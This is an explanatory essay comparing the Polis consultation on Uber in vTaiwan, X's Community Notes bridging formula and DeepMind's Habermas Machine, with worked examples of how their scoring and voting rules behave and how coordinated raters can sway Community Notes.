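The conversation ran for four weeks in the summer of 2015. Organizers invited groups of taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and they advertised on Facebook to recruit people from a range of regions and a balance of men and women. Small and colleagues put the turnout at close to 2,000 people, while the online magazine Shareable reported 3,000. Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes in *Sorting a Public*, the most detailed independent study of the data. By their figures, the average participant voted on about 27 comments, or 14% of the total.

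Moderators removed about half of the comments because they were unclear, off topic or repetitive, and the seven-vote rule excluded several hundred people. That left 98 comments and 1,238 participants. The participants weren't a random sample, and the organizers told them that the system was meant to find the range of groups and what they had in common, not to count how many people held each view. Seventy per cent agreement on Polis therefore isn't an estimate of how much of Taiwan's population agrees.

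According to an account by Tang, excerpted in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, four groups formed in the first few days and quickly merged into two, one in favour of Uber and one opposed. This division accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The map's second dimension, which had more to do with attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%, so the map leaves out more than 70% of the variation.

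Moats and Tseng criticize the division into two groups because they see a single spectrum with two poles on the published map, which the software has coloured as two groups. They also read the comments in the order people wrote them, and found more nuanced positions and more potential for dialogue than a split between supporters and opponents suggests. Their objection is strong because the software cannot report fewer than two groups.

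Still, the two camps agreed on a good deal. Both thought that Uber should carry liability insurance, that regulation should be fair and that safety came first. One of the most popular comments called on the government to face the challenge from Uber while improving its supervision of taxis, so that taxi passengers got service of the same quality. Small and colleagues observe that several of these subjects became divisive when comments worded them differently. For instance, opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi service could be better. The camps also disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated. This is good evidence that open-ended statements can reveal agreement that a fixed questionnaire would miss. But some of the agreement probably came from general wording, as it would with the town's statement about its roads.

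The organizers used a simpler test than the consensus score to set the agenda for the public meeting. In *Questions about Uber*, Tang confirmed to Rashbrooke that they had put forward only recommendations with at least 80% agreement, a threshold that represented all of the majority group plus half of the minority. Neither A nor B in the example above would have passed.

Six recommendations appeared on the screen at the meeting. They included fair regulation that did not protect vested interests, a way for Uber to pay tax that would convince the Taiwanese public, and controls as strict as those on food and medicine. Tang told the audience that some of them contradicted one another, but that they were what people thought.

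The threshold arithmetic described earlier shows how this could happen. A threshold of 80% guarantees consistency for at most four propositions, and six would need more than 83%. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if everyone had voted on all the propositions, and almost nobody had. The public that Polis described therefore held inconsistent positions, and a person had to point this out.

The people presenting the result also condensed it into a short, consistent version. At the meeting, Tang showed a slide from a legal research institute that summarized American practice in three points: authorities should supervise these services, the companies must pay taxes, and they must register and disclose their insurance. Tang later described the Taiwanese consensus in very similar terms, as a demand that Uber pay taxes, display its registration and show proof of insurance. The overlap may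 only mean that Taiwanese and American concerns were alike.

### The same votes under other rules

The UberX votes are public, so others can apply different rules to them. *Proportionality Press*, by Maly, Nardi and Rey, presents a website that does this for several online discussions. Its UberX page offers seventeen rules for choosing a few of the 197 comments to represent the whole conversation. The page scores each selection on popularity (the total number of agree votes its comments received) and inclusion (the share of participants who agreed with at least one of them).

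An invented example shows why the rules differ. Suppose 60 people support Uber and 40 oppose it, and there is room for two of three statements. All 60 supporters, and nobody else, agree that Uber's service is better than a taxi's. All 40 opponents, and nobody else, agree that Uber competes unfairly. Finally, 45 supporters and 30 opponents agree with the third statement, that passengers need insurance.

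| Rule | Statements chosen | Popularity | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Insurance, better service | 135 | 90% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Better service, unfair competition | 100 | 100% |
| Method of equal shares | Insurance only | 75 | 75% |

Approval voting picks the statements with the most agreement. The Chamberlin–Courant rule picks statements so that as many people as possible agree with at least one, and here it drops the only point the two camps share. The method of equal shares gives every voter the same amount of imaginary money to spend on statements. With 100 voters and two places, each voter gets one coin and each statement costs 50 coins. The 75 people who want insurance pay two-thirds of a coin each. Neither camp can then afford its own statement, so the second place stays empty unless another rule fills it.

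An official would learn from the first list that people want insurance and like Uber, from the second that the public is split, and from the third that it wants insurance. All three accurately describe the same 100 people.

The strongest agreements in real conversations probably don't depend this much on the rule. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) tested selection rules on a range of Polis datasets, most of which had several comments with nearly universal approval. It removed every comment that more than 60% approved of, because the fairness standards it tested were otherwise trivial to meet. Comments that almost everyone supports will do well under most rules. The choice of rule matters more for the remaining places on the list, which could show where people disagree.

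### The meeting of 27 August 2015

The public meeting brought together Uber, the taxi company Taiwan Taxi, the chairman of a Taipei taxi association, academics, and officials from the ministries of transport, finance and economic affairs. Tang, who moderated, later put attendance at 1,875, according to Shareable. The live broadcast had nearly 200 viewers when the meeting closed, so the larger figure may include everyone who watched at any point.

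Each side used the Polis results to support the case it already had. The transport ministry replied to the recommendations by arguing that Uber was running a taxi business because it set the prices, trained the drivers and dispatched the cars. It added that taxi drivers had low incomes and that the cities already had too many of them. Uber's representatives showed questions they had picked out and reported that 80% to 90% of participants hoped for new regulations. Another speaker objected that most people might well think Uber's drivers weren't employees, but that this was a matter for the law.

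The sharpest exchange concerned Uber's claim that it insured each trip for up to NT$20 million. One participant repeatedly asked for the name of the insurer and a copy of the policy, and Uber's representatives had neither with them. They agreed to send the policy to Tsai's office after the meeting.

Shareable's account, published the following year, goes further and reports that Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. Uber's side was more guarded at the meeting. It said that professional licences were manageable but that the requirement to buy new vehicles was a serious obstacle, and that it would be a pity if Taiwan only wanted one more taxi company. The taxi association's chairman was willing to cooperate if Uber worked with licensed taxis. These were opening positions, and Tang described the meeting as part of the opinion-collecting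 stage, with at least another 30 days of online discussion to follow.

### From consensus to regulation

The results were substantial for an online consultation. On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus, according to Shareable. From that July, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and high-end app-based services became legal as long as they didn't undercut existing taxis. Moats and Tseng confirm that the consensus went into the legislative process and that the ministry revised several clauses.

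The government also acted outside the consensus. In July 2016 Tang said that the new administration had devised three tactics of its own to move UberX drivers into legal alternatives (SayIt, 2016). The first was to cancel Uber's permission to invest in Taiwan. Taxi drivers also kept protesting. Tang said this was partly because the consultation had left out taxi associations from other cities, since UberX hadn't yet expanded there when it began.

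The dispute intensified again in 2019, when the transport ministry amended Article 103-1 of its transport regulations. The new clause required rental cars to charge by the hour or day and return to the garage after each trip, which made it very hard to use them for Uber. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei on 21 April. Hochen Tan, a former transport minister, wrote in the Taipei Times that the clause's unstated purpose was to exclude Uber and protect the established taxi fleets. After the ministry approved the clause in May, Uber complained that officials had ignored 7,000 public comments.

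Uber now operates in Taiwan as a registered taxi fleet, and taxis may use surge pricing. The same law lets people in rural areas form cooperatives that carry passengers. Tang thinks Uber became a taxi company because social norms required it, not because anybody forced it to. The fines on Uber drivers, the threat to Uber's investment and the 2019 clause are hard to reconcile with this view. Still, the final arrangement arguably satisfies much of what both camps asked for in 2015.

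However much influence the consultation had, nobody was responsible for defending its result afterwards. The participants never met again as a group, and none of vTaiwan's four steps covers what happens if a later ministry wants a different rule.

### The record beyond Uber

Other subjects on vTaiwan included Airbnb, online alcohol sales, corporal punishment and the sharing of sexual images without consent. By the organizers' count in 2018, the process had handled 26 national issues, more than 80% of which led to decisive government action. Such action can be guidelines, an official announcement or a law, so the figure doesn't measure how many laws changed.

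Several things limited how widely the government could use vTaiwan. Most people with a stake in an issue had to be online, and Tang joked at the Uber meeting that this ruled out the legalization of marijuana for good. Tang also told Rashbrooke that the process would be much more limited if a government were unwilling to admit that it didn't have the answers yet. Revel and Pénigaud quote Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, as saying that its conversations are "labor-intensive to moderate effectively" and that the results are often dense.

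The government also built its own platform, Join, which Small and colleagues describe as vTaiwan's successor. Join includes Polis, and about half of Taiwan's citizens had subscribed to the platform by 2020. It also hosts petitions. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* describes one in which a group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks for better access to menstrual products. The authorities approved the proposal in March 2017. But the 7,000 comments that Uber accused the ministry of ignoring were also on the government's participation platform. Taiwan's Alignment Assembly and a project called the Recursive Public have since used Polis-style consultation on rules for AI.

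Defenders and critics disagree mainly about what a consultation like this is for. Tang told Rashbrooke that any agreement counted as progress, and that one aim was to share "crowd-sourced agenda-setting power". Participants had some of that power because they wrote nearly all the statements, but the organizers wrote the prompt, removed about half of the comments and set the 80% threshold. Moats and Tseng would like such platforms to make more use of what people write and less of how they vote. That would make it easier to see where people's views overlap, but a person or a model would have to interpret the text.

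## Community Notes: ranking by agreement across divides

After a Polis consultation, officials decide what to do with the result. Community Notes, the fact-checking program of the social network X, uses a published formula instead. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and the formula, a form of bridging, determines which notes appear under the post for every reader. Volunteers wrote 1.6 million notes in the program's first four years, so researchers have had far more data on it than on Polis's consensus score.

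### What a ranking rewards

Aviv Ovadya, who studies how technology affects society, made the general case for bridging in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). Ovadya argued that ranking systems affect which posts people write as well as which ones they see, because attention brings money, power and status. Most large platforms rank by engagement, showing first what they predict a user will click on, comment on or keep watching. The choice of measure affects what people make. For example, when YouTube switched its main measure from views to watch time in 2012, video makers gained a reason to make longer videos. People pay close attention to threats and to attacks on rival groups, so engagement ranking gives politicians and journalists a reason to supply both. Ovadya concedes that researchers disagree about how much division the ranking itself causes.

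Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, illustrate the alternative to engagement ranking with posts that members of two parties have liked or ignored. Engagement ranking puts a post high in someone's feed if similar people liked it, whatever everyone else thought. Bridging puts the post both parties liked at the top and the most divisive one at the bottom. Ranking by majority approval differs from both, because the larger party could put a post at the top without any votes from the other side.

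Ovadya and Thorburn want systems that increase understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively without having to believe the same things. A system that showed people how much they had misjudged their opponents' views would count as bridging even if nobody changed their mind about the issue.

### From ratings to a score

Twitter, as X was then called, began the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it recommended a note if at least 84% of the note's ratings were "helpful". That rule works badly when people rate by party. Early contributors tended to mark notes from the other side as unhelpful, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a research review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026).

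Twitter's staff then built a replacement, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful"; "somewhat helpful" counts as 0.5, as the explainer *Community Notes by X* sets out. The model predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean captures the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater term measures one person's leniency, so approval from somebody who likes every note adds little. The two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, represent viewpoint. When their signs match, their product is positive and the model predicts approval. When their signs differ, it predicts disapproval. The note's score is the note term, which measures the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.

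The software starts from the mostly empty table of ratings and searches for the values that reproduce the known ratings with the least error. It gets no information about anyone's politics and doesn't use the text of the notes.

Often several sets of values fit the ratings equally well. Suppose that the overall mean is 0.25 and that every rating of a note comes from raters whose factor is +1, all of whom call it helpful. The note term and the note factor then have to add up to 0.75, but the ratings don't determine how to divide it. A penalty on large values does. It is five times as large for the note term (0.15) as for the factors (0.03), so the division with the smallest total penalty gives the note factor 0.625 and the note term only 0.125. Praise from one side therefore counts mostly as evidence of the note's slant.

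A note appears if its note term is at least 0.40, and the program labels it "not helpful" if the term is −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay at "needs more ratings".

To see what this does, we can treat the two statements from the Polis example as notes and add a third. The same 80 people are on one side (factor +1) and 20 on the other (factor −1). The overall mean is again 0.25, nobody is unusually lenient, and the penalties are small enough to ignore.

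| Note | Helpful, large side | Helpful, small side | Helpful overall | Note factor | Note term | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% | 0.35 | 0.30 | No |
| B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |
| C | 80 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 88% | 0.30 | 0.45 | Yes |

For note A, the prediction is 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.90 on the large side and 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.35 = 0.20 on the small side, which matches the votes. Under the old 84% rule, only note C would have appeared.

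In this simple case the note term is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, minus the overall mean, so the sides count equally, whatever their size. The midpoint also penalizes rejection by one side less than Polis's multiplication does. Most of the small side rejects note C, yet it gets the same score as B, whereas Polis would score C at 0.40 and B at 0.47.

X has added many rules since 2022. *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to X's published guide, documents a new way of labelling notes unhelpful. The guide also sets a higher bar for a note that gets an unexpected number of "incorrect" ratings from people the model did not predict would give them. Unlike the note term, this rule gives weight to a particular reason for disliking a note.

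### Whose verdict it is

The resulting collective position is unusually narrow, a yes or no on one note under one post. The formula scores each note separately, so two displayed notes can contradict each other. The program also produces no answer most of the time. The town that required more than 75% support before taking any position had the same problem with its roads. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% of the notes written in the first four years never left "needs more ratings".

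Volunteers reach these verdicts. X requires them to have six months on the platform, a verified phone number and a clean record, and they mostly rate the notes they come across. A small group accounts for much of the activity. One account, apparently automated, wrote 33,186 notes, nearly all of them warnings about cryptocurrency scams and fake accounts. The position shown under a post is therefore that of the active contributors, and X's other users have no vote.

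The contributors also did not choose the divide that a note has to bridge. Wojcik and colleagues gave each person and note a single factor because adding a second only reduced the error on ratings held back for testing from 0.076 to 0.073. The model therefore has to represent every kind of disagreement on one scale. Revel and Pénigaud, following a suggestion from two other researchers, suspect that fitting the model produces a polarized spread of factors even when the ratings are not polarized. Polis has a similar flaw, since it always reports at least two groups.

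Twitter tested whether its inferred divide corresponded to a real one by surveying users outside the program about their party and whether they found particular notes helpful. Democrats rated the notes chosen by the new formula about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the simpler rules, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. This is good evidence that the factor captures something close to party, since the model didn't use party data. Even so, in a later survey nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

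The procedure is partly circular, because raters earn a say in the verdict by agreeing with an earlier version of it. The software fits the model once and gives every note a provisional label. It then drops raters who agreed with those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes did badly, and fits the model again. This removed about half of the raters in the 2022 data. Only ratings made before a label existed count towards the 66%, which stops people from copying the answer, but a contributor who dissents often and for good reasons still loses her vote. Community Notes' *Contributor scores* defends the filter as a way to limit misuse, since "a diverse set of raters" has consistently found these contributors unhelpful.

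### What a note does to a post

Wojcik and colleagues ran two main surveys. In December 2021 they showed 7,387 Twitter users misleading posts, some with notes and some without. People who saw a note chosen by the new formula were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw the post alone. Notes chosen by the old 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%, no more than the average for notes chosen by any of the tested rules. In April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 new notes, notes chosen by the formula reduced agreement by 26%.

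The lower figure is probably the better estimate. Twitter used the December survey to choose among candidate formulas, and the formula that does best in such a comparison tends to look better than it is. But the April set included some notes that scored too low to appear on the site, which may have lowered the result. When the researchers asked whether a post was accurate, rather than whether people agreed with its claim, they found no significant effect. They speculate that some readers accept that a claim is false but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

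Behaviour on the site also changed. Twitter showed notes to some users at random and hid them from others, and those who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts they were attached to. Twitter ran the experiment itself, but random assignment during ordinary use is a strong design. Mohammadi and colleagues report later work by outside researchers with similar findings, including a study in which reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared.

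People also seem to trust notes more than plain warning labels, and the same review suggests that the explanation in a note is part of the reason. But in one of the reviewed studies, replies to a post contained 13.2% more anger and 16.0% more moral outrage after a note appeared, and the effect was stronger for political posts. A formula can therefore choose notes that both sides accept and still leave the argument angrier than before, so selecting content this way may not lead to bridging in Ovadya and Thorburn's sense.

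### Notes that never appear

Most proposed notes are never displayed. From January 2021 to January 2025, 8.3% of notes reached "helpful" status, and only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever displayed one. In a more recent count on Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*, 10.9% of about 2.18 million notes were visible.

The notes that do appear come late. Mohammadi and colleagues give an average delay of 26 hours. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harms, found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. According to one study in the review, a post has usually reached 80% of its audience after 15 hours. If a note then halves the remaining sharing, it prevents roughly a tenth of the total. The figures of 25–34% and nearly half apply only once a note is in place, so they don't measure the program's overall effect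 on misinformation.

Notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to appear. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 attracted 90 proposed notes, more than any other post in the data, and none of them has appeared. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election and found that X never showed 74% of them. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that notes reached only 10% of a sample of widely shared false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024.

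Some of these notes had too few ratings, while others had many raters who cancelled one another out. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that contributors may also spread their ratings too thinly when several notes compete under one post. More ratings would help where they are too few or spread too thinly, but would do little where raters cancel one another out, because there the formula is working as designed.

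ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, argues that trust in the program may conflict with its ability to handle controversy. X could publish more notes on contested subjects by lowering the threshold for publication, but readers would then see more notes that their own side rejects, and might trust the program less. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by varying the threshold.

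### Coordinated rating

A score that needs both sides gives each side something like a veto, and a small group can try to use it. In the worked example, note B has 0.05 to spare. If four more people from the small side rated it unhelpful, its approval there would drop from 70% to 58% and its score to 0.39, and the note would vanish. The same trick on the large side would take 14 people. Publishing a one-sided note is also possible. Note A would appear if seven extra people on the small side called it helpful, although they would first need a rating history that placed them on that side. (These sums hold everyone's factors fixed, which the real system doesn't.)

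Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes one such attempt. The owner of a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers, had posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X, and a note refuting it reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found at least twenty other instances of this channel or another urging subscribers to rate notes. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though the note might have lost its status through ordinary ratings anyway.

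Simulations support the concern. Mohammadi and colleagues review work in which researchers ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 artificial datasets and found that a small fraction of biased raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) trace a weakness to the model itself, which gives all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. They propose a version that also accounts for quality, intended to need fewer ratings and better resist manipulation.

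### Other platforms and AI writers

The method has spread beyond X. Meta announced in March 2025 that it would use notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, presents them as a replacement for outside fact-checking organizations. The newsletter *The Log Out Report* reported at the launch that Meta would use X's open-source algorithm and that more than 200,000 people in the United States had signed up. Notes appear on Meta's platforms when contributors who normally disagree find them helpful. Meta's *Helpful Community Notes* lists the feature as available only in the US. TikTok has adopted a similar approach.

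Language models have meanwhile begun to write notes. In one experimental system, Supernotes, a model reads all the notes proposed for a post and drafts new ones. A second model predicts how a varied panel of contributors would rate each draft, and the highest-scoring draft becomes the Supernote. Real contributors rated these notes as significantly more helpful than the best ones people had written. This test was needed because the second model only predicts ratings.

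X now accepts notes from AI programs that have earned entry by the quality of their earlier notes, and contributors with a strong record can ask for an AI draft and refine it with others. People still rate the notes. This division of labour, which researchers had also proposed, seems sensible because AI can easily draft fluent notes, but judgments from both sides of a divide are scarce. However, ratings are already the bottleneck, so a large number of AI drafts could leave fewer ratings for each note. A program that learns from published ratings will also get better at producing notes that the formula scores highly, and a high score does not guarantee that a note is true.

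Some researchers have simulated the crowd itself. In one study that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, AI agents with invented backgrounds classified claims as true or false more accurately than human crowds did. Using such agents as raters would speed up the process, but a displayed note would no longer be evidence that any two people who usually disagree had agreed about it.

### Who controls the rule

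X publishes its code and data, so anyone can download the ratings, run the scorer and check that the right notes are showing. The essay *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023) praises the program on these grounds as "surprisingly close to satisfying the ideal of credible neutrality". Outsiders have used the published code and data to find faults, simulate attacks and try rival formulas on the real ratings, much as others did with the UberX votes. When the program began, no other large platform had opened its moderation to this kind of checking.

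The ranking rule is public, but the public does not control it. X deploys the updates itself, and in 2024 it wrote in its code repository that it was more likely to accept outside edits to the documentation than to the algorithm, although it was looking for ways to open up the algorithm too. X also influences which notes get enough ratings. According to Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, contributors see a tab of ten posts whose notes need ratings, and X selects the posts to make it more likely that people with different perspectives rate each note. That purpose is reasonable, but selecting the posts gives X some control over the agenda.

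Meta writes on its page that "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written – the community does." That may be accurate about individual notes, but Meta decided to have notes, who could contribute, where they would appear and what formula would score them. A company could hide note B in the example by raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50, without changing any ratings. Outsiders could detect the change on X, but contributors have no vote on it and no way to reverse it except by leaving.

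### Does bridging bury justified minorities?

Clyde (2022) was an early critic of Ovadya's proposal. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, he described it as favouring content that narrows divisions inferred by an algorithm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing Ovadya and Thorburn's work, lists the risk of amplifying mainstream views at the expense of minority ones among the open questions. Many reforms began as ideas that one side found outrageous. In 1900, for example, a demand that women should vote would have done badly on any score that required support from both camps, while "family life is important" would have done well.

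There is some evidence that Community Notes on X favours bland notes. Contributors give lower ratings to notes that are emotional or cite sources they see as politically biased. This seems more like a virtue than a defect in a fact-check. It would matter more if a platform ranked every political post this way, because anger is sometimes the right response to events.

Revel and Pénigaud add that a statement can bridge two sides without representing most people on either. In their example, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support one statement, while 30% and 35% support another. A rule that selects the statement with the highest support on its less favourable side would choose the second, which about two-thirds of each party does not support. Community Notes avoids this problem because it has a fixed threshold for showing a note. If the overall mean were 0.25, the two statements would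 score 0.20 and about 0.08, and neither would appear.

Ovadya's main reply is to compare bridging with the alternatives. No ranking is neutral, and even a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. Instead of bridging, most platforms have ranked by engagement, which has no particular tendency to favour justified minorities over hateful ones. Bridging also protects some minorities from being outvoted, as note A shows. Ovadya suggests that the people affected should decide what a platform rewards, through what he calls platform democracy. This is attractive, but they would need a procedure for deciding, and that procedure would raise the same questions about majorities and minorities.

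A better defence of Community Notes is that contributors judge only whether a note adds helpful context, not which policy or party to choose. When the system errs, it usually shows no note, which leaves a misleading post standing but does not suppress anyone's view. The objection is much stronger against using bridging to settle what a public wants, because failing to reach a decision there favours existing policy.

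Even so, the formula protects a minority only if its single line separates that minority from other raters. Suppose that 2% of raters are blind and a note makes a false claim about screen readers, the programs that read web pages aloud. Opinions about screen readers don't divide by party, so the note's factor would be close to zero and its score would depend almost entirely on its overall approval. If every blind rater rejected the note and everyone else rated it "helpful", it would appear with 98% approval.

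## The Habermas Machine: group statements chosen by a simulated election

The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is an AI mediator that reads participants' opinions and writes statements meant to express common ground. Community Notes, by contrast, chooses among notes that volunteers have written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, by their account, proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

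The participants never talk to one another. The design is based on caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups of up to five people worked through three questions in about an hour, spending about 15 minutes on each. The questions included whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatize the National Health Service.

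1. Participants had five minutes to write a private paragraph giving their view, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. The system offered them a few group statements, normally four. They rated and ranked these privately, and the software combined their rankings to find a winner.
3. Each person wrote a private critique of the winner.
4. The system wrote revised statements from the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. Participants rated and ranked these too.
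5. Participants chose between the original winner and the revised one.

Before and after the session, participants also rated how much they agreed with a short position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". They knew that an algorithm had written the group statements.

The Habermas Machine uses two language models, both based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. The larger one writes drafts, and DeepMind tuned it on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The smaller one reads one person's opinion and one draft, and scores how much that person would agree with the draft. DeepMind trained it on pairwise comparisons taken from earlier participants' rankings. If one draft scores one point higher than another for a participant, the model predicts a 73% chance that she prefers it.

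For each statement that participants see, the larger model writes 16 drafts. The smaller model predicts how each group member would rank them, and the software counts these predicted rankings in a simulated election to select one. Participants see four statements, so the system writes 64 drafts and discards 60 before anyone votes. Participants then pick the winner, but only from the four drafts selected using predictions of their own votes.

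### Counting the rankings

The software counts both the predicted and the real rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs. An option that beats every other option head to head wins, as B would with Mackie's 100 ballots. Sometimes there is no such option. Suppose, for example, that nine people rank three statements.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
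| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to one of the others. The Schulze method also counts indirect victories, which are chains of direct ones. A chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, and C's direct win over A has a strength of only 5, so A ranks above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 6, and B's chain to A through C has a strength of 5, so A also ranks above B and wins. With three options, the method amounts to ignoring the narrowest victory in the cycle.

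DeepMind chose this method because it keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. When one model writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions, many will be similar. If the software counted only first choices, supporters of a popular compromise could split their votes among seven versions of it and let an unpopular draft win.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think this is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters see as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half of the voters prefer the insult, it wins, however many neutral drafts there are. They also point out that the protection against copies is fragile when voters do not treat similar drafts identically.

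The proposed standard would give every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. With five people and 16 drafts, one person could block the three drafts she likes least, and two people could block any draft if both ranked the same ten drafts above it. At least one draft always survives, since five people with three vetoes each can remove only 15. When Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for invented people, the Schulze method sometimes picked statements that fell well short of this standard. Nobody has shown how often this happens with real groups, but the flaw in the rule does not depend on the simulation.

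### The 2022 version

An earlier system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), combined people's predicted agreement scores rather than their rankings. It could pick the draft with the highest average score, or the one whose lowest individual score was highest. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this approach assumes strength of feeling is comparable between people, and that it may reward those who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems but discard information about how much people care.

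Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between these rules in average agreement or in the least satisfied member's agreement. This suggests that the outcome depends little on the counting rule, perhaps because one model wrote all the drafts. However, two statements can earn equal ratings and still commit the group to different things.

In another test, the researchers left some participants' opinions out of the system's input without telling them. Those participants were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement. The output therefore depends on what individuals write, which is a minimum requirement for any claim to represent them.

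A group statement can respond to an opinion without reporting it accurately, as one of the paper's examples shows. Three people considered whether to lower speed limits. One thought the higher limits were fine but some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, should come down. Another wanted lower limits because of pollution and road deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The system wrote that "speed limits are currently appropriate" and called for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fast driving.

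Two of the three presumably favoured lower limits in built-up areas, but the statement leaves this out. It combines the reasons of the person who wanted the biggest change with the conclusion of the person who wanted the least. All three might still have endorsed it, since nobody objects to enforcement near schools. The researchers picked this example at random, and one example cannot show how common the problem is.

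### Tests against people and simpler versions

Tessler and colleagues compared the 2024 system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. The mediator was a randomly chosen member of each group, who wrote group statements after some training and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the system, and preferred the system's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the system's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for length (the system's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105).

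A margin of 56 to 44 over amateur mediators is modest, and it does not show how the system would compare with professionals. The comparison is still valuable because participants could choose a statement that the system had not written. In the ordinary procedure, the same models produce all four statements on the ballot.

A separate panel of 155 people judged the system's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express their writer's personal opinion. The panel's ratings of the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly on whether they summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary credits the system with higher "perceived fairness", which this result does not support.

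The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. According to their 2026 paper, the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements, apparently more than training the model to write better drafts. If so, the smaller model's guesses about people are the most important part of the system, and any systematic error in them would affect the shortlist.

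Critiques also helped. Across three sets of groups totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it. To rule this out, the researchers ran 50 more groups in which everybody wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system without access to the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher than those that did not.

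### Did the groups already agree?

Participants were less divided after the sessions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides typically moves a group's score by 40 points, so this is equivalent to about one net change of sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

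Some participants endorsed the group statement without changing their minds, as they would if the system had only found agreement that already existed. They reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds, and in 66.6% they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the better expression of their current view. Both must have happened in at least 26.9% of rounds, and in those the system found wording that suited views people already held.

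The eight-point rise, by contrast, reflects people changing their views. In 30.1% of rounds, participants reported that they had moved closer to the group's opinion, so the process produced some of the agreement it then measured. Any good discussion also produces some agreement, so the important question is what changed people's views.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether agreement rose simply because people learned what the others thought. In 75 further groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements, and their agreement did not change. In an exploratory analysis, agreement rose by a similar amount after human mediation in the rounds where the human's statement had beaten the system's. A good shared statement seems to matter, whether a person or the system writes it.

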